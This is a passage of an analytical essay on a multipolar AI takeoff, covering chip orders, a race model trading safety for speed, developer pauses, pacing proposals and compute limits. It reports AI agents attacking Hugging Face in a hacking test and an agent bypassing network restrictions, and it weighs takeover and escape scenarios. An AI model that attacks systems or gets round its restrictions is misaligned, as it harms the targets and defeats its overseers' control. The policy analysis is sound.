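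A shortage of experiments therefore makes the 2029 hardware more valuable and a fast takeoff less likely. People who think compute will hold back AI research have good reason to want that hardware, but they are also predicting that a fast takeoff won't happen before it arrives. People who expect thinking to replace experiments easily need another reason to buy it.

Late hardware may also still be valuable because it lets a company run larger models. Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that one of Nvidia's upcoming rack systems would let companies like OpenAI serve much larger flagship models to all their users. He thinks this would bring OpenAI to where Google and Anthropic were in 2026–2027 thanks to Ironwood, a generation of Google's own chips. He thinks OpenAI could get there sooner only if Google let it build gigawatts of those chips before 2028–2029.

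If the jump comes from a method that works best in large models, a laboratory without suitable racks might have the method but be unable to use it widely. Racks delivered in 2029 would still matter a great deal to that laboratory. If the method works as well in small models, as Hoogland thought reasoning training did, existing chips can run it, and the new racks mainly let the laboratory run more copies of the model.

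We can also measure a delivery's value by how long software improvements would take to provide the same gain. If software efficiency triples each year, raising effective compute tenfold takes 25 months. At six times that pace it takes about four months, and at 20 times it takes less than six weeks. In a takeoff at that last pace, missing a tenfold delivery sets a laboratory back less than six weeks. By this measure, the critics of the 2029 order are right, because a given number of chips saves less time when software improves faster.

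That stops being true when software progress levels off. If two laboratories have equally good software and can't improve it further, they differ only in their chips. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of its AI, and the other can't catch up by finding a better method. At the height of the takeoff, a tenfold delivery of hardware was worth a six-week lead. Now the lead lasts until a rival builds the same amount of hardware.

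At today's speeds, the first part of a large site takes one to three years to build, and a chip factory takes four to five. AI would probably shorten these times by designing better equipment and managing construction. But a developer whose buildings are half finished in early 2028 would be well ahead of one that cancelled its order in 2026, even if both had the same AI to help. It would also have a claim on memory and chips that other buyers might want much more by then.

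Hardware that arrives after the takeoff can still help determine which developer is strongest in 2030, but only if several developers remain independent and suppliers honour their contracts. Chips ordered in 2026 are worth much less if one developer has already gained a decisive strategic advantage, because that developer decides who gets them. They are also worth much less if AI-run industry can replace today's chip factories within months, because they soon become a tiny share of all chips.

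Chips that are good at training today's language models could also be poorly suited to the brain-like systems that Byrnes expects. He thinks these systems would need very little compute, and a laboratory that developed one might be able to run more copies on its existing chips than it could find work for. But a rival with ten times the chips could run ten times as many copies once there was enough work for them.

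### Chips that already exist

A developer that expects a takeoff before its ordered chips arrive can look for chips that are already running, starting with its own. If half of its chips serve customers, it can double its research compute within days by cutting off those customers. In the crossing-time model, when no delivery is pending, doubling the leader's compute at the start saves nearly eight months if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, under four months if it falls tenfold, and about two months if it falls sixtyfold.

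The actual gain might be smaller, because the same chips increasingly do both training and inference, the running of finished models. According to Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, the head of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team thinks people should stop separating the two. He described models that ideally run all the time, produce samples, train on them and keep getting better. If serving customers already helps to improve the model, a laboratory that stops doing so loses some of that improvement as well as the revenue.

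The lost revenue alone would be large. OpenAI took in over $20 billion in 2025, so nine months without customers would have cost it about $15 billion. A company might accept that if it was sure it was in a takeoff, but probably not if it thought the chance was one in five. If it was wrong about the takeoff, its customers might not come back.

Renting chips lets a developer keep its customers, but only works if others will rent to it. A developer with AI that can do most professional work could earn far more from each chip than an ordinary cloud customer, so it could offer a very high price. Cloud companies might still refuse to break long contracts, and some of them are competitors. At the end of 2025, renting every operating chip in the world would have given OpenAI at most seven to ten times the compute it had.

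That figure assumes a single buyer, but in the multipolar scenario several laboratories would want the same chips. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute were using roughly 6.5 million H100-equivalents, and others had 5 to 10 million more. If four laboratories had divided those remaining chips equally, OpenAI's compute would have roughly doubled. The laboratories would bid up the price, so most of the benefit might go to the chips' owners.

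Second Thoughts compares the recent spread of AI to that of the World Wide Web in the 1990s, which was fast because many people already had computers and modems. It describes a shift in 2026 from spare compute to a shortage. Once the spare chips are in use, more compute has to come from new factories and data centres, including those already on order.

A merger or a government order could move chips faster than the rental market. In the *AI 2027* forecast, the American government shuts down rival companies' AGI projects and sells most of their compute to the fictional leader, OpenBrain. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* treats this as a variation on an OpenAI business plan. Gyges argues that it would be extremely good for OpenAI if the government liquidated the company's competitors and let it absorb their staff and hardware.

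Based on figures for the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had three to four times its own compute if it had taken over most of what the other four large developers used. That would be a big gain for one company, but it would also end the multipolar scenario.

How far existing chips can replace the order depends on how fast software improves. In the model, if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, the leader needs 3.3 times as many chips immediately to meet it before the order arrives. Taking over its rivals might provide that many, but an equal share of the rental market would not, so the order would still determine when the leader met the requirement. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the leader meets it before delivery with its own chips, and renting more lets it do so a few months sooner.

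Followers can rent too. A follower that finds four times as many chips removes the leader's compute advantage, leaving only the four-month delay in learning new methods. For a follower with plenty of money, rented chips in 2027 might be worth more than a larger order for 2029. The leader therefore has a reason to rent those chips first, even if it has no immediate use for all of them.

### Ordering before anyone knows the speed

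A developer has to decide on its order years before it knows which of these cases it is in. Suppose an order returns 1.5 times its cost if no takeoff ends before delivery, and nothing otherwise. On average, the order at least breaks even if the chance that no takeoff ends before delivery is 67% or more. If the hardware is still worth half its cost after a fast takeoff, because it can run more AI workers or be rented out, the chance needs to be only 50%.

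The chance can be much lower if the developer doesn't have to commit all the money at once. According to one estimate in the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, a campus of 100,000 H100 chips costs $4.9 billion in total, of which the land, buildings, cooling and power make up around $500 million. Nearly all the rest goes on chips and networking, and buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months. A developer could therefore prepare a site now and decide much later whether to buy the chips and networking.

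Suppose the return is the same as before, but the developer pays a tenth of the cost now and the rest only if the takeoff hasn't happened by the time it needs to buy the chips. It loses a tenth of the cost in the fast case and gains half of the cost in the slow one, so it should at least break even if the chance of the slow case is 17% or more. The participant who expected the decisive period in 2027 but thought 2032 was plausible could easily support an order on those terms.

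Waiting can also make the chips cheaper. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows 39% a year, nearly doubling in two years. The commenter quoted earlier expects Nvidia's profit margins to mostly disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of its data centres by 30–60%. During a takeoff, though, prices would probably rise, since every laboratory would want more chips at once.

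Developers do change their plans. Futurism's *OpenAI cuts spending plan* reports that OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030, less than half its original $1.4 trillion commitment. An announced total is therefore partly an option to expand, which lets a developer reserve sites and suppliers and decide later how much of the plan to carry out.

Some of the return comes from ordinary business and doesn't depend on a takeoff. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, when its computing power was 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW. That is about $10 billion a year per gigawatt. OpenAI said more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster, though growing demand for AI could also have driven up both compute and revenue.

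At that rate, a site like Abilene would bring in $10–12 billion a year. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the full cost of building its compute, not just the chips, at $22–28 billion. Recovering that would take more than two years of revenue, before paying for electricity, staff or research, so a data centre that opens in 2029 needs paying users until at least 2031. Demand should be high if the takeoff has happened by then and left a working market for AI. If it hasn't happened, the developer needs today's growth in demand to continue.

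The 17% figure depends on buying chips late, which a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could make impossible. Suppliers may want firm orders and large deposits years ahead, which would move the break-even chance back towards 67%. Power is also becoming a larger part of the early cost as more developers build their own plants. A laboratory that expects a fast takeoff therefore has the strongest reason to order sites it can open in stages, under contracts that let it cancel or resell the last ones.

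## How developers and governments act when several are close

The four laboratories also have to decide how long to spend making their systems safe. A laboratory with no rivals could test a new system for a year before using it for research. In the opening example, a second laboratory will have the first one's method by the summer, so a month of extra testing shortens the first laboratory's lead by a month.

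### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this choice into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

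score = c − s

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A mediocre team can win by dropping its precautions if μ is small. Doing so helps little if μ is large, because ability then usually decides the race.

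Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for its Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
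|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Four teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| Four teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. One exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

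When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety follows a simple rule, up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

Suppose that dropping all precautions would save a team six months, so a three-month lead counts as 0.5. At full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. Its rival could then catch up only by taking no precautions, which guarantees a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same leader can choose complete safety. With a one-month lead, the safety level falls to 0.17 at full enmity and 0.33 at an enmity of 0.5.

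### How well the model fits the scenario

The version of the model in which teams know every team's capability fits leading developers best, because they publish test scores and sell access to their AI systems. It fits less well when they keep their strongest systems to themselves. Leading developers are also close in capability, which is the dangerous situation in that version.

The model ends when one team finishes, so only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption doesn't fit the multipolar scenario, in which four laboratories finish within months of one another and any of them could cause a disaster. If each took an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 19%. That chance would be closer to 5% if all four used the same methods and tended to fail in the same circumstances.

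The model also assumes that safety work only hurts a developer's chances of winning. In practice, a developer whose AI ignores instructions loses research time and customers, so some safety work helps it compete. Real developers can also make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that these could let teams escape the equilibrium, but add that secrecy makes the necessary trust harder to build. Hiding progress from rivals may therefore make an unregulated race safer but harder to end.

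### Pausing alone

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough, whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

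Anthropic's reasoning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is close to that of the race model. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

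GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second reason. Under the old policy, reaching a dangerous level of capability would have triggered expensive measures or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change, points out.

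Both reasons are sensible, but a pause that depends on a significant lead is least likely when developers are close, which is when it's most needed. Leading companies have often matched one another within three months. If they went through a takeoff that close together, perhaps none would have a large enough lead to pause.

Under its current policy, Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so a developer whose effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year would need 81-fold growth in a year to meet the second condition.

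In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That rate is close to the policy's threshold, but the threshold covers capabilities overall and uses progress before AI contributed much as its baseline. METR's researchers had access to internal data and staff, so their estimate is better evidence than the engineers' own impressions of their productivity.

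OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its AI agents got out of control. In July, a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

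OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models after it paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A pause by one leading company was therefore not enough to make the others hold back their products. The releases don't show that anyone sped up to exploit the pause, because the companies must have done most of the work on the first of these models before OpenAI stopped.

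### Proposals to slow everyone down

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its main point is that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece 2026).

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

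Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agreed almost at once and that Elon Musk was supportive, while President Trump was sceptical.

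Anthropic then delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it could improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, where he repeated that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

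The size of the loss depends on the pace of progress. If software efficiency triples each year, a developer that makes no progress for six weeks ends up with about 12% less effective compute than it would have had. At six times that pace, it ends up with less than half of what it would have had, and at 20 times, about a twelfth. Anthropic's loss should be smaller than these figures because, as UA.News notes, its smaller research projects continued.

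Developers give up the least by pausing before a takeoff, but according to Amodei's argument, a pause is most useful once there are powerful models to study. AI systems that do research could ease this conflict by speeding up safety research too. Researchers might then get more safety work done in six weeks during a takeoff than in six months today, provided that people can trust the AI doing the work and check its results.

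*Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, casts doubt on whether anyone outside the company can tell if the delay happened. It points out that nobody else saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Evaluators inside the company could check the dates of a training run, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. But Anthropic still decides by itself when its safety work is good enough for training to start.

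### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level, which he considers optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months.

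If the longer wait extended the four laboratories' nine-month takeoff by its full length, the takeoff would last 21 to 27 months and end in 2029, when the ordered data centres were due to open. The order, which looked useless in a fast takeoff, would then be useful again. These durations are an upper limit, because developers could use older models for research in the meantime and might choose to release fewer, larger improvements. A slower takeoff would also make each month of the leader's advantage less dangerous to the others.

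Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit, a ceiling on how far AI may surpass people that would rise as safety methods improve. UA.News reports that OpenAI would track capability by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and publish its results regularly. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate it differently. The proposal doesn't specify a penalty for breaking the limit, and without one the race model gives little reason to expect every company to obey.

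Publishing such scores could also be dangerous, because each company would learn exactly how close its rivals were. In the race model, that knowledge tends to make an unregulated race riskier. Evaluators would avoid some of this problem if they confirmed that a company was keeping an agreement without revealing how good its models were.

Other critics distrust whoever would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video company that uses AI, says Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that regulating the largest laboratories would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports stronger regulation but objects to Anthropic's wish to lead the race while making it safer. He argues that the company encourages its rivals to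 go faster by racing to stay ahead, and Amodei himself accepts that a company can set an example on safety from second place.

### Why cheap training weakens limits on compute

Governments could slow all developers at once by limiting how much computing power they may use for training. Barnett describes a system in which states ban training runs above a certain size, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check one another's compliance. People could still use existing models. The system works only if training a dangerous model requires a large cluster.

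Better algorithms undermine a limit on training compute in two ways. A developer in a monitored data centre can train a dangerous model without exceeding the limit, so governments have to keep lowering it. Eventually, a developer can train such a model on a group of chips too small to attract monitoring.

Suppose a model that can automate AI research takes 10²⁷ operations to train, and the largest unmonitored cluster can perform 10²⁴ in a reasonable time. The cluster's owner would need a 1,000-fold gain in training efficiency to train an equally capable model. That takes 6.3 years if efficiency triples each year, 2.3 years if it grows twentyfold each year and 1.7 years if it grows sixtyfold. A sudden tenfold gain, like the one reasoning training produced on some tests, would cut the 6.3 years to about four and the 2.3 years to about one and a half.

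The two higher rates measure catch-up progress, so they apply best once a dangerous model exists for a hidden developer to learn from. If governments act before anyone has built such a model, the limits should last longer.

Barnett thinks restrictions lasting more than a few months would probably have to cover research on better algorithms as well as chips. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people able to advance frontier AI, but this would help little once AI could do the research. By then, watching only large clusters would also be inadequate, because a finished model can run on a few chips and its weights, about a terabyte, fit on a cheap hard drive. Nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

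In a fast takeoff, the first developers to cross the threshold would still be using some of the world's largest clusters, so monitoring could find them. Governments would have to act before then and might have only months of warning. Stopping the next hundred developers would be much harder, because each would need fewer chips than the one before.

Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do to limits on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A limit on capability doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. But Barnett points out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. For a model that can automate research, a test after training may come too late. A limit on compute is cruder but applies before the model exists. Governments could set both limits and use the one on compute to decide which training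 runs need close inspection.

### Whether several winners are safer than one

The best argument for several winners is that they would make it harder for any one developer to seize power. A lone developer with transformative AI would face people who had nothing comparable. If three other developers had similar systems, they could look for the first developer's intrusions, fix software vulnerabilities before it could exploit them, and give governments equally capable AI. Amodei makes the related point that well-built AI will be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. Le Pogam's worry about officials with too much control applies even more strongly to a single company that nobody could resist.

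This protection works only while the rivals remain close, and in a very fast takeoff a rival three months behind could do very little to restrain the leader. Defence may also be harder than attack. Someone attacking with an engineered disease, for example, needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everyone. Rival AI systems also protect people only if people control them, because four systems that all ignored their developers might restrain one another without helping anyone else.

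The opposing view is that close rivals have reason to attack first, even if neither wants a conflict. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and fears what its rival will do with equally good AI. The leader must act within those two months. The rival knows this, so it has a reason to sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model first.

This danger seems limited between companies in the same country. They have no armies and depend on a government that can send police to their data centres. Secret theft or sabotage is more plausible than open attack. The danger is greater between the United States and China, though an attacker would have to expect retaliation, including with nuclear weapons, unless its AI could disarm the other country completely. Barnett warns that a war between them would make cooperation on AI almost impossible and increase the pressure to build stronger systems.

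A second argument against having several winners is that the least careful one determines everyone's risk. If one escaped or misused system could do irreversible harm, three careful laboratories wouldn't make up for a reckless fourth. Defenders of several winners can reply that other developers might contain the harm, whereas nobody could correct a lone winner's mistake. They can also reply that a single winner is safer only if it is careful, and that a race for sole control gives every contender a strong reason to cut precautions.

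Each side is more convincing about a different danger. Having several winners protects against a company or government that wants to dominate the rest, as long as the winners stay within weeks of one another or progress slows down. It protects much less against an accident or a weapon that any one of them could release. Fewer developers would be better for that danger, provided that racing wasn't what reduced their number.

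An agreement to slow down would help with both dangers, and four companies under two governments could plausibly monitor one another closely enough to keep it. Efficiency gains make this harder because, as training gets cheaper, more developers could build the same systems, and the agreement would have to cover them too.
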